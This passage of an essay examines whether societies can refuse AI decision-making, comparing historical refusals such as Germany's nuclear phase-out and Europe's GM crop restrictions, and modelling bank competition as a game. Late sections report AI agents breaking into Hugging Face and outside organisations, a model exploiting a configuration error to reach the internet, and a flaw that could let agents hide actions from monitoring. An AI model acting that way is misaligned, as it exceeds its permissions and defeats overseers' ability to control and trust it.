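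| Effect of the closures | Cost per year (2017 dollars) |
|---|---|
| More expensive generation and imports | $1.6 billion |
| 36 million more tonnes of carbon dioxide, at $50 a tonne | $1.8 billion |
| 1,100 more deaths from air pollution, at $7.9 million each | $8.7 billion |
| More illness from air pollution | $0.2 billion |
| Lower accident risk and less nuclear waste | −$0.2 billion |
| Total (differs from the sum because of rounding) | $12.2 billion |

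The total was about a third of 1 per cent of Germany's gross domestic product, and most of it depends on the monetary value assigned to a life. At $3 million per life, one of the lowest values in use for Germany, the total falls to $6.4 billion. A separate calculation using data from air pollution monitors near the plants put the cost of the deaths at $4.3 billion instead of $8.7 billion. Closing reactors may also have led Germany to build more wind and solar power, which would reduce the total to $10.4 billion. *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out* (Jarvis, 2022), the revised version published in a journal, gives a range of €3 billion to €8 billion a year.

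Closing Germany's reactors early appears to have cost far more than the reduction in accident risk was worth. Jarvis and colleagues calculated that the closures would cost about $250 billion over 21 years. An accident on the scale of Fukushima might cost $750 billion, so Germany would break even only if the chance of one in that time was one in three. They cite an estimate that the world has an even chance of such an accident every 60 to 150 years. Germany had less than 4 per cent of the world's reactors, so its own risk over 21 years was probably about 1 per cent at most. Toulouse School of Economics' *The costs of nuclear phase-out in Germany* (2020) acknowledges that critics can dispute the study's assumptions, but concludes that doing so would not close the gap between costs and benefits.

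Estimates for the whole phase-out are less reliable. WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, attributes 24,000 early deaths to the phase-out, assuming that fossil fuels replaced nearly all the lost electricity, but Jarvis and colleagues found that imports replaced about a fifth of it. *What if Germany had invested in nuclear power?* (2024) concludes that Germany would have spent and emitted less if it had backed nuclear power from 2002. *Critical response to the scientific article*, by Wietschel, Breitschopf and colleagues at Germany's Fraunhofer institutes for applied research, challenges that conclusion. Estimating the cost of a bigger nuclear programme requires guessing what new reactors would have cost to build, whereas Jarvis and his co-authors only needed to know what existing ones cost to run.

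In 2015, 81 per cent of Germans still supported the nuclear phase-out. One reason may be that they couldn't see its greatest harm, the deaths from burning more coal, since no doctor can say which patients died because a particular coal plant ran for longer. In Grist's *The cost of Germany going off nuclear power*, Jarvis said the debate had mostly concerned electricity prices and carbon emissions.

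Germany's refusal of nuclear power has also outlasted the head of government's support for it. Brussels Signal's *Germany’s shut down of nuclear plants a ‘huge mistake’, says Merz* (2026) reports that Chancellor Friedrich Merz called the shutdown "a serious strategic mistake". Former plant managers told the government that a restart was technically feasible, according to World Nuclear News' *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants* (2026). But *Merzi sõnul oli tuumajaamade sulgemine suur viga*, a report by Estonia's public broadcaster ERR, describes a restart as unlikely because of the expense and the technical and regulatory obstacles. Restarting a reactor becomes harder for a later government the longer it stays closed.

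### Genetically modified crops and golden rice

In 1998 the EU approved MON 810, a maize genetically modified to make its own insecticide. Several governments blocked approvals of other modified crops until 2004. A World Trade Organization panel ruled in 2006 that the EU had unduly delayed approvals, but most European farmers still couldn't plant the crops. Since 2015, EU law has let each member state forbid their cultivation without proving that they endanger health, and more than half have done so. Spain and Portugal still grow MON 810. Shops and food companies helped enforce the refusal, because food made from modified crops must be labelled and many supermarkets didn't want to stock it.

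Europeans refused to grow genetically modified crops but still use them. The EU imports millions of tonnes of soya a year, mostly genetically modified, to feed its animals. This gives European livestock farmers cheap feed, so the refusal costs less than a complete ban would.

Julian Park and colleagues estimated in *The Impact of the EU Regulatory Constraint of Transgenic Crops on Farm Income* (2011) that European farmers were forgoing between €443 million and €929 million a year. They counted gains from crops such as maize, soya, sugar beet and oilseed rape, but only on land with a pest or weed problem that a modified variety would help solve. Even the higher figure is well under 1 per cent of the value of what European farms produce.

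In 2013, Jack Heinemann and colleagues found that maize yields in western Europe had kept pace with those in the United States without genetic modification. But soil, weather and subsidies also differ between the two regions, and a modified crop can save a farmer money on insecticide without raising yields. The comparison makes a huge loss unlikely but doesn't rule out one of the size that Park's group calculated.

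Delaying golden rice may have done far more harm. Ingo Potrykus, Peter Beyer and colleagues announced the rice in 2000, after adding genes that make the grain produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Children who lack vitamin A can go blind and are more likely to die of infections. Greenpeace and other groups campaigned against the rice, regulators required years of tests, and in 2013 protesters tore up a field trial in the Philippines. In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to let farmers grow it commercially, but a court there revoked the permit in April 2024.

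In *The Economic Power of the Golden Rice Opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated the harm India suffered from the delay in approving golden rice. A government can't easily undo the effects of approving a crop, so it may be sensible to wait for more information. Wesseler and Zilberman compared the value of waiting with the health benefits of approving the rice at once. They concluded that waiting made sense only if the government believed that golden rice would cause at least $199 million of harm a year. They estimated that Indians lost about 1.4 million years of life over a decade because of the delay.

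This estimate assumes that the rice was available from the early 2000s. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover argued in 2016 that it was not ready and that opponents were not mainly to blame. The first version produced little beta-carotene, and later versions yielded less in trials than the varieties farmers already grew. If Stone and Glover are right, slow plant breeding accounts for much of the loss. The two explanations overlap, because restrictions on field trials also slow breeding. AI Impacts describes a similar effect in nuclear power, where engineers who built fewer plants learned less about building them cheaply and safely.

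### Heritable editing of the human genome

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm in a way that future generations can inherit. Scientists and governments almost everywhere reject using edited embryos to start a pregnancy. In 2020, Françoise Baylis and colleagues found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited it, five of them with possible exceptions, and that no country explicitly permitted it. Since 2015, the US Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications to do this.

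The Chinese scientist He Jiankui broke this norm. In November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to try to make them resistant to HIV. Scientists around the world condemned him, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made such work a specific crime. His small team had needed no rare equipment to defy the refusal. Still, his punishment was severe enough to deter others, and no other scientist has announced such a birth.

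There is little basis for estimating the harm done by refusing to edit the genes of human embryos. Couples who carry a gene for a serious disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose one without it. Testing fails to help only in rare cases, such as when both parents have the same recessive disease and every embryo will inherit it. Those couples can still adopt or use a donor, so the refusal prevents a very small number of people from having a healthy, genetically related child.

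Refusing to edit embryos could eventually deprive people of much more than it does now. In 2025 Peter Visscher and colleagues argued in *Nature* that editing several genes at once might one day greatly reduce a person's risk of common illnesses such as heart disease and diabetes. Nobody can yet do this safely, but American start-ups have begun raising money to research embryo editing. So far hardly anyone has had a strong reason to break the refusal, and we don't know whether it would survive a treatment that millions of parents wanted.

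### Firearms in Tokugawa Japan

Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to Japan in 1543, and Japanese smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Warlords used them in the civil wars before the Tokugawa shoguns took power in 1603. In *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), Noel Perrin argued that Japan then deliberately went back to the sword. By his account, the government took control of gunmaking, required gunsmiths to get permission for each order, and gradually ordered fewer guns. He thought the samurai, the warrior class, resented a weapon that let a peasant kill a trained swordsman.

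*Paths Untaken* lists this episode as a 250-year ban on firearms, but historians have challenged that description. In *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (2009), David Howell showed that guns were common in the countryside, where farmers used them against the boar and deer that ate their crops. The authorities licensed these guns instead of banning them. Samurai also kept guns but rarely fired them in battle because the country was at peace. If there was a refusal, it concerned the use of guns against people. Peasants who rose up against their lords rarely shot at them, even though many villages had guns.

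No one can reliably say how much this restraint harmed Japan, because long peace and isolation would have left the country behind even without any dislike of firearms. Japan's rulers restricted foreign contact and fought no major foreign war for more than two centuries, so outdated guns did them little harm. In 1853, American warships arrived to demand trade, and Japan could not match their weapons. Japanese lords then hurried to buy and copy modern guns.

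### Which refusals gave up something valuable

Many cases in the collections may have ended simply because the technology was poor or uneconomic. Batteries in the early twentieth century stored very little energy, for instance, which is a simpler explanation for Americans abandoning electric cars than Maas's suggestion that they saw petrol cars as more masculine. Maas accepts that motives are hard to recover, but warns that once a government has dropped a project for moral or political reasons, later observers may make the opposite mistake and assume that it could never have worked.

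One way to check whether a refusal made a difference is to see whether people who were free to use the technology did so. Germany's closure of its nuclear reactors easily passes this test, because the reactors were already built, were cheap to run, and closely resembled ones that other countries kept open. Germany's ban on building new reactors is weaker evidence, because new reactors have been expensive in many countries, although safety rules are one reason for that.

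Genetically modified crops were also useful to farmers, so Europe gave up a real benefit by refusing them. Farmers in the United States, Brazil and Argentina chose them for most of their soya and maize, and a 2014 review by Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim found that adopting them raised farmers' profits by 68 per cent on average. The gain was larger in developing countries, so Europe's loss was not enormous. Golden rice is a mixed case because it was unfinished when the argument over it began and became usable while the argument continued.

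Of the four cases, only Germany's nuclear closures and Europe's refusal to grow genetically modified crops clearly show a society turning down a technology that worked and was profitable. Heritable gene editing isn't yet safe enough for responsible doctors to want it. Guns were useful in war, but Tokugawa Japan had stopped fighting wars. The two clear cases refute the claim that societies always adopt whatever is profitable, but they aren't enough to estimate how likely societies are to refuse AI decisions.

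### How AI decisions differ

The conditions that made these refusals possible are mostly missing for AI decisions:

| | Can outsiders detect a breach? | Who must comply? | Who would gain by breaking the refusal? | Military value | What people refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | Easily | Four companies | Plant owners and people who breathe polluted air | Low | A large object |
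| Modified crops in Europe | Yes, by testing the plants | Farmers and a few seed companies | Farmers and seed companies, modestly | None | A product |
| Heritable editing | Often only if someone talks | Clinics and laboratories | Few couples now, perhaps many later | None at present | One use of common laboratory tools |
| Guns in Tokugawa Japan | In part | Lords, gunsmiths and villagers | Anyone planning a war or revolt | High, but with no foreign war | One use of an object that people kept |
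| AI decisions | Rarely | Nearly every employer and public agency | The organisation itself, in wages and time | High in war, low in a benefit office | One use of software that is already everywhere |

AI probably differs most from the technologies refused earlier in how hard its use is to detect. AI Impacts observes that anyone can recognise a nuclear plant early in its construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. A rule against AI decisions is even harder to enforce, because the same program may be allowed to summarise a claim but not to decide it. Inspectors can test a maize plant for an added gene, but they cannot tell from a letter rejecting a claim whether the official who signed it thought about the case.

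Those who would gain from AI decisions would also have to refuse them. Much of the benefit of German nuclear power was cleaner air for the public, so no company had a reason to fight for the full benefit. A bank that replaces its loan officers with AI, by contrast, keeps the savings. AI Impacts likewise expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily than that of nuclear power or geoengineering. Even modest savings would tempt an organisation to break a rule against AI decisions.

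Maas lists several features that helped earlier refusals, including a long wait before a technology made any money, control by a single institution, and public aversion. He considered all of them absent or weaker for AI. The first two are certainly missing, since many companies already sell AI. Public aversion looks stronger than it did when he wrote in 2022, at least in the United States, where the Rutgers survey found hardly anyone willing to let AI make final decisions about jobs or parole.

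*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that regulators can prevent an invention much more easily than they can stop an existing one from spreading. This suggests that refusing AI decisions would be hard, because the software is already in most offices. Europe's restrictions on growing genetically modified crops are a partial counterexample, since farmers elsewhere were already growing them successfully. But Europe could import animal feed from those farmers, and its own farmers had to buy any modified seed from suppliers that governments could regulate. A country that refused AI decisions could similarly import goods from companies managed by AI, but its own managers would already have the software.

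Military pressure played little part in the four cases. Reactors and maize offer little advantage in war, and Tokugawa Japan had no foreign enemy at its borders. We therefore can't infer from these cases whether a state would keep its officers in charge of targeting while an enemy let AI choose targets faster. The abandoned nuclear weapons programmes on Maas's list are more relevant, but some of those states had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, and a bomb programme needs rare materials that inspectors can look for.

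A refusal of AI is also much easier to reverse than Germany's refusal of nuclear power. Germany would need years and a great deal of money to restart its reactors, so a chancellor who regrets the phase-out can do little about it. A benefits agency that regretted reserving decisions for officials could switch on the software that afternoon. With no physical obstacle to reversal, the agency's rule would have to survive every election and budget cut.

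Vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers may be a closer parallel to AI decisions than the four cases, because researchers could obtain the virus and the volunteers but not permission. An ethics committee has to approve a trial, and a company that ignored the committee could lose its reputation and be unable to sell the vaccine. AI Impacts notes that regulators are blamed if they approve something harmful but seldom suffer for blocking something good. This makes them likely to refuse reliably, sometimes with terrible consequences.

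A similar committee could refuse AI decisions in organisations that already need permission to operate, such as banks, hospitals and insurers. A bank that secretly let software decide its loans would then risk its licence, which is worth more than the wages it saved. An ordinary manager needs no licence to decide whom to promote, so he could ask a chatbot and sign its answer without risking anything comparable.

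## Whether a refusal survives rival firms and states

Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to weaken limits on AI decisions, because a firm that waits for a manager to decide will lose customers to one that doesn't. This is a danger for firms that compete without a common rule. But a government can remove the pressure by penalising every firm that lets AI decide, and some decisions, such as whether to pay a housing benefit claim, are made by public bodies that have no competitors. Refusal is hardest in war and in the race between AI companies, where nobody can yet penalise all the rivals.

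### Two firms with and without a penalty

Suppose two banks compete for the same borrowers, and each must choose whether loan officers or software will decide applications. The table gives invented yearly profits in millions of dollars.

| | Bank B keeps people deciding | Bank B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A keeps people deciding | A earns 3, B earns 3 | A earns 0, B earns 5 |
| Bank A delegates | A earns 5, B earns 0 | A earns 1, B earns 1 |

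If only one of two rival banks lets AI make its loan decisions, that bank answers applicants within minutes, pays fewer staff and takes the other's customers. If both do, neither has this advantage. They cut their interest rates until borrowers receive most of the savings, and each bank still has to pay for the software and its mistakes.

Bank A earns more by delegating its loan decisions to AI, whether or not Bank B does the same. If B keeps its loan officers, A earns 5 by delegating and 3 by keeping its own. If B delegates, A earns 1 by delegating and nothing otherwise. B has the same incentives, so both banks delegate and earn 1 each, although they would have earned 3 each by keeping their loan officers. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It explains how managers who all dislike AI decisions could still adopt them.

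If the government imposes a penalty of 3 on any bank that delegates, both banks will keep people deciding. A bank that delegates alone earns 2 instead of 5, which is less than the 3 it would earn by keeping its loan officers. If its rival delegates, a bank loses 2 by doing the same and earns nothing by keeping its loan officers. Both banks therefore earn 3, and neither pays the penalty. Any penalty above 2 has this effect. With a penalty between 1 and 2, one bank would delegate and the other wouldn't, because a bank would gain by delegating only if its rival didn't.

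These figures assume that inspectors catch every breach. If they catch half, a penalty of 3 costs a bank only 1.5 on average, and a bank again profits by delegating when the others don't. To deter it, the penalty would have to exceed 4, or 20 if inspectors caught one breach in ten. A bank can hide a breach by having someone sign whatever the software decides, so a government that can't tell these signatures from real human decisions may need penalties larger than a bank could pay.

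The banks might also restrain each other without a government. Suppose they compete every year, and each keeps its loan officers only as long as the other does. A bank that delegates gains 2 in the first year and then loses 2 in every later year, because both banks then earn 1 instead of 3. Delegating is worthwhile only if the bank values next year's profit at less than half of this year's, and most firms are more patient than that. But each bank has to notice when the other delegates, which is much harder in a market with fifty banks. Competition law might also stop them from agreeing to keep their loan officers.

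Nobody has measured the real profits, and different figures would give a different result. If software made expensive mistakes, a bank that replaced its loan officers while its rival kept theirs might earn only 2, and would have no reason to do so. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026), in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, treat how AI developers, users and regulators respond to one another as a question for future research. They expect that small changes in incentives or regulation could have large effects that depend on what happened earlier.

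The game also leaves out the borrowers, who pay less when both banks delegate. A rule against delegating that raises each bank's profit from 1 to 3 may do so at the borrowers' expense, so firms may welcome a refusal for reasons unrelated to keeping people in charge.

### A rival outside the rule

A penalty doesn't affect a foreign lender that offers loans online from a country where software may make lending decisions. The domestic bank earns nothing, while the foreign lender earns 5. The bank still obeys the rule, since delegating would cost it 2, so people continue to make its lending decisions. But most of its customers leave, which gives its owners good reason to lobby for repeal.

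The government can prevent this by making the same rule a condition of lending to its residents. The foreign lender then faces the same choice as the domestic bank and will hire loan officers if the market is worth more to it than the savings. The EU already regulates foreign companies this way. The GDPR applies to companies anywhere that offer goods or services to people in the EU, and the AI Act covers some foreign companies if people in the EU use the output of their systems.

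Countries can also set conditions on how foreigners make a product. In 1989 the United States restricted imports of shrimp from countries whose fishing fleets did too little to avoid drowning sea turtles. The World Trade Organization's appeal judges found in 1998 that the United States had applied the restriction unfairly, but accepted a revised version in 2001. An American inspector can look at a fishing net, but would find it much harder to learn whether a manager or a program runs a foreign furniture factory, because the chairs look the same either way.

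Conditions on market access don't protect a firm's sales abroad. Suppose a furniture maker has one foreign rival, faces the same profits as the banks, and sells half its goods at home. It earns half of 3 at home, where the rival must follow the rule, and nothing abroad, where the rival delegates. Its total of 1.5 is more than the 1 it would earn if both firms delegated everywhere, but the rival earns 4 and can spend the difference on better products. A furniture maker that sold less than a third of its goods at home would be worse off than with no rule at all, so refusal is harder for a small trading country than for the EU or the United States.

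A large market may also lose its influence. If delegation made the rest of the world grow by 7 per cent a year while the refusing country grew by 2 per cent, the country's economy would halve relative to the others in less than 15 years. Foreign firms would then lose less by staying away, so a condition that worked at first could gradually stop working. Nobody knows whether delegation would make such a difference to growth.

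Many decisions face no foreign competition because no foreign rival can make them. A woman who has lost her job can't take her housing claim to another country's benefits office, and a prisoner can't choose a faster parole board. An agency that keeps its officials will face budget pressure because it has to pay them, but it won't lose claimants to a competitor. California's law on dismissals is somewhere in between. It binds every employer with workers in the state, including foreign firms, but an employer that objected strongly enough could move the jobs elsewhere.

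### Whether technology leaves societies a choice

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and that social choices barely alter it. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) applies this view to AI, arguing that humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever it decides, and that bans only delay them. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil expect AI that replaces workers to eventually outcompete AI that assists them, so they consider full automation of the economy inevitable. They also consider it desirable.

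Their first evidence is that inventions tend to appear as soon as they become possible. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered the same way of smelting aluminium in 1886. The Aztecs and the Spanish, after more than 10,000 years apart, both had irrigation, currency and professional armies. This is good evidence that one inventor's refusal rarely stops a technology from appearing. It is much weaker evidence about refusing AI decisions, because a society can require people to make parole decisions without preventing anyone from inventing software that could make them.

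Barnett and colleagues also argue that governments fail to control technologies that bring quick and overwhelming advantages. In the 1990s, for example, the United States tried to restrict strong encryption, but the software spread over the internet and the effort collapsed within five years. They dismiss nuclear power as a counterexample because coal and gas do the same job at a similar price. They consider nuclear weapons, which have no substitute, the real test.

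By that test, societies should be able to keep many decisions human-only. For example, an official can substitute for software that assesses benefit claims. She is slower and more expensive, but the claims still get decided. Barnett and colleagues also concede that governments may be able to delay a technology or regulate its use, which is what a human-only decision requires. Their argument is strongest where AI becomes so much faster or better that a person is no longer a real substitute.

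Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate the whole economy, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. They therefore have a commercial interest in persuading talented people that resistance is pointless. This doesn't make them wrong, but it is a reason to check whether they looked hard for counterexamples.

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition selects among societies. A society that adopts a useful technology can conquer or outgrow its neighbours, or frighten them into copying it. Given enough time, the technologies that help societies win will therefore spread even if most people dislike them. Japan's rush to buy modern guns after American warships arrived in 1853 fits this account well.

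Dafoe's mechanism is only as strong as the competition driving it. He accepted that determinism describes large populations and long periods better than single decisions in one place, where people's choices matter more. A country that lets its factories fall behind may eventually lose out to rivals, but a rival seems unlikely to conquer or outgrow a country because officials rather than AI decide who gets housing benefit.

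In *Technocalvinism*, Drago replies to Barnett and colleagues that societies often leave useful technologies unused. The Aztecs, for example, put wheels on toys but not on carts. Drago objects that if determinists can answer that Mexico got carts in the end, no delay could count against their theory. He is right that this answer would make the claim unfalsifiable, but his example also fits Dafoe's theory, because the Aztecs did without carts while none of their neighbours had any, and a conqueror then brought them.

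Renewable energy is Drago's better example. Governments subsidised wind and solar power when both were much too expensive to compete with coal, and both are now competitive. He wants investors and engineers to do the same for AI that helps people work instead of replacing them. If loan officers with AI assistants became as good and cheap as software alone, a bank would lose little by keeping them. He thinks this has to happen soon, while ordinary people still have wages to spend on such tools. Drago co-founded an AI company, Workshop Labs, so he may have a commercial interest in this future.

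Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that determinism treats humanity's present lack of coordination as permanent. He argues that people have become better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose among technologies. He describes a race between those who build tools for coordination and those who build AI that makes human labour worthless. His objection shows that past competition doesn't prove determinism, but it gives no reason to expect coordination to arrive in time.

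Belief in the determinist forecast may itself make refusal harder. Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that people who expect AI to transform society feel pressure to get there first. In the banking game, a manager who believes that a lone delegator earns 5 will replace her loan officers even if the true figure is 2. If her rival believes it too, both banks will earn 1 and may never discover that delegating alone would have earned only 2.

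### Whether armies can keep people in charge

Unlike firms, states at war have no government above them to impose a penalty, and a defeated state can lose far more than profit. An army that lets AI choose targets may be able to strike before its enemy's officers have finished deciding. Electronic jamming gives armies another reason to remove human approval, because a drone that needs a pilot's approval cannot strike once the enemy cuts the radio link.

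The decision to launch nuclear weapons may still be easier to reserve for people than the decision to attack a truck. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each country has reason to want this of the other, since a false alarm in either country's automated system could destroy the other's cities. A state with missiles hidden in submarines also gains little from automating the decision when its rival hasn't, because it can retaliate after an attack and so has little need to launch a few minutes sooner.

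That agreement is not legally binding, and neither country can inspect the other's command system. It also does not prohibit using AI to judge whether an attack has begun and to recommend a response. A president with only minutes to decide might approve the recommendation as automatically as a benefits official approves a draft.

Governments have found it much harder to agree on conventional weapons. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that a person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where. Countries have discussed such weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 member states. At a conference in Geneva that ended on 21 November 2026, they agreed to have a group of government experts develop an international instrument within two years.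 The experts will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

This was progress, since earlier meetings had only discussed what an instrument might contain. But about 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed their approach, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. The convention works by consensus, so a single country can block a new rule. In a UN General Assembly committee in October, 163 states had supported a resolution calling for negotiations. Refusal therefore has wide support, but not from several of the states whose restraint matters most to the others.

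Supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere and leave the opponents out, as campaigners and friendly governments did for anti-personnel landmines in 1997. More than 160 countries eventually joined that ban, which has presumably saved many civilians, but the United States, Russia and China did not. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all gave notice that they would leave, because they had come to fear an attack by Russia, which was not bound by the ban. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the major powers could fail in the same way.

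Compliance would also be harder to check than it is for landmines, which inspectors can count. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look identical to one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other. Anews notes that public information doesn't always reveal how much people were involved in a particular attack. So an army that suspects its enemy of cheating has little evidence to reassure it.

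A supplier can refuse even when its government doesn't. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, would not let the US Department of Defense use its models for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, though the department wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless': US judge blocks the Pentagon blacklisting of Anthropic* reports that when negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth labelled the company a supply chain risk, which shut it out of certain military contracts. Anthropic warned that this could cost it billions of dollars.

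In August 2026 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. In September an appeals court in Washington sided with the government in a separate lawsuit. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) describes the ruling as a victory for President Trump. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one judge dissented and that Anthropic was weighing its next step.

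Here the government's penalty was for refusing to delegate, the opposite of the penalty in the banking game. Anthropic's limits could keep its own models out of autonomous weapons, but the department could still look for a supplier with fewer restrictions. The company's stated reason is that today's models aren't reliable enough to make lethal decisions, so better models could remove its objection to autonomous weapons even without pressure from rivals.

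### Whether AI companies can slow themselves down

AI companies decide how fast to build more capable models and how much of that work to give to their existing models. Their recent attempts at restraint mostly concern training rather than reserving decisions for humans, but they are a good test of whether a company will give up an advantage that its rivals could take.

In February 2026 Anthropic removed from its safety policy a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the game, a company that refuses alone gets nothing, so a promise to refuse whatever rivals do is hard to keep. But a company six months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be first.

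In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, also said that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Its signatories, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to slow AI development across the industry. They didn't ask for a slowdown yet, because they thought the means of carrying one out were missing.

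Companies did pause some work that summer. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own models breached outside organisations during tests. These security failures were embarrassing, so both companies had good reasons to pause regardless of what their rivals did. The pauses are evidence that a company will stop to fix a fault, which is easier than giving up a working system that gives it an advantage.

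In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Within nine hours the four biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, were more cautious about what would follow, citing competition at home and with China, the companies' hopes of raising money on the stock market, and opposition from Trump.

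OpenAI's next pause began later that month, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. The company tightened its security and resumed training on 1 October. Three weeks later, the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research reported new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations had not verified the fixes. A rival deciding whether to show similar restraint would have had to rely on OpenAI's own account of them.

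On 30 November, Anthropic announced a more expensive step, postponing the first stage of training its next major model from November to January 2027. It said it would wait longer if its security was still inadequate. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that smaller research projects continued and that the company was moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and related work, on top of dozens already moved.

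Anthropic will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the state of the art. During that time, it won't use the model for research meant to make the next one more capable. This brief refusal to delegate gives human researchers time to study a model before it helps build its successor. Staff may still use the new model for safety and security research once they have checked that it is safe to use internally.

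Amodei wants a law requiring all companies at or near the frontier to wait longer, about 60 to 90 days. If a company produced a major new model every six months, a 14-day wait would take up about 8 per cent of the time between models, and a 90-day wait about half. Anthropic can keep to the 14-day wait on its own, but probably not the 90-day wait if its rivals start using their new models at once. According to Mynavi News, Amodei also wants independent evaluators inside each company, with access similar to an employee's, and authorities with the power to stop unsafe training. His proposals would provide both the penalty and the inspections that the banking game requires.

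The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that Amodei's plan would protect large companies from new competitors that can't afford to comply. The article adds that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The objection is serious because an agreement to slow down looks much like a cartel, and an evaluator may hesitate to offend a client that pays so well. But a rule can benefit incumbents and still reduce a real danger. A publicly funded inspectorate would answer part of the objection, since companies couldn't choose or pay their own inspectors.

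Anthropic hopes other companies will copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic has to build very capable AI to have this influence, which also encourages others to race. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) argues that the size of the risk depends on the choices of the people who build and govern AI. If so, a law in one country would not cover all of those people, and American companies could eventually be in the same position as the domestic bank with a foreign rival.

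### When a refusal can hold

The banking game and these cases suggest four conditions that help a refusal survive competition. The competitors should share a market, so that one authority can penalise all of them or shut them out. Someone must be able to check who is really making the decisions. The refuser's loss must be small compared with the penalty for cheating or the benefit of continued restraint. Where no authority covers everyone, rivals must reciprocate.

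A refusal doesn't always need all four conditions. A national rule can work without reciprocity if the government controls access to the market, and an agency without competitors needs neither reciprocity nor control of market access. Between hostile states, reciprocity has to replace the penalty, so checking matters more, because each side will keep its promise only while it believes the other is doing the same. The table applies the conditions to some of the decisions discussed above.

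| Decision | Can one authority bind all rivals? | Can outsiders check who decides? | What would the refuser lose? | Do rivals hold back too? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granting housing benefit | There are no rivals | Yes, with audits | Money for salaries | Irrelevant |
| Lending to residents | Yes, through licences | Yes, with audits | Some profit | The licence would require it |
| Managing an export factory | Only for sales at home | Hardly | Sales abroad | Not without a treaty |
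| Launching nuclear weapons | No | No | Little | China and the US say they will |
| Choosing targets in battle | No | Rarely | Possibly the war | Major powers oppose binding rules |
| Using a new AI model to build the next | Within one country | With evaluators inside companies | Weeks or months of progress | No common rule exists |

A refusal is most likely to survive in housing benefit and lending, which are also close to the decisions people told pollsters they wanted humans to keep making. It is least likely to survive in export factories and battlefield targeting. AI research could go either way. Only a few companies work at the frontier, and they depend on large data centres, so they are easier to supervise than millions of managers.

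These conditions can weaken as AI improves. Suppose better software raised the profit of a bank that delegated alone from 5 to 10. The penalty needed to deter it would rise from just over 2 to just over 7. If the government left the penalty at 3, which used to be enough to make both banks obey the rule, one bank would delegate, pay the penalty and take the other's customers.

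## How to estimate the cost of refusing AI decisions

The more a society loses by refusing AI decisions, the harder it is to keep refusing, so anyone who proposes a refusal should know what would be lost. Decisions may cost more in wages and be wrong more often, the economy may produce less, and technology may advance more slowly. For a single benefit claim, the loss may be a few dollars of an official's time and a slightly higher chance of error. The economy could lose almost nothing or most of what AI would have added, depending on how much work is reserved for people. Slower research could do the most harm because it could delay cures, but a society can have people decide parole and benefit claims without slowing research much.

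### What one decision costs

Suppose an agency decides a million claims a year. If officials get 5 per cent of them wrong and software gets 2 per cent wrong, leaving the decisions to officials adds 30,000 mistakes a year. If the error rates are the other way round, it prevents 30,000. Researchers estimating the cost therefore have to start by finding out which is more accurate. They should also test officials who can see the software's answer, since most rules would allow this.

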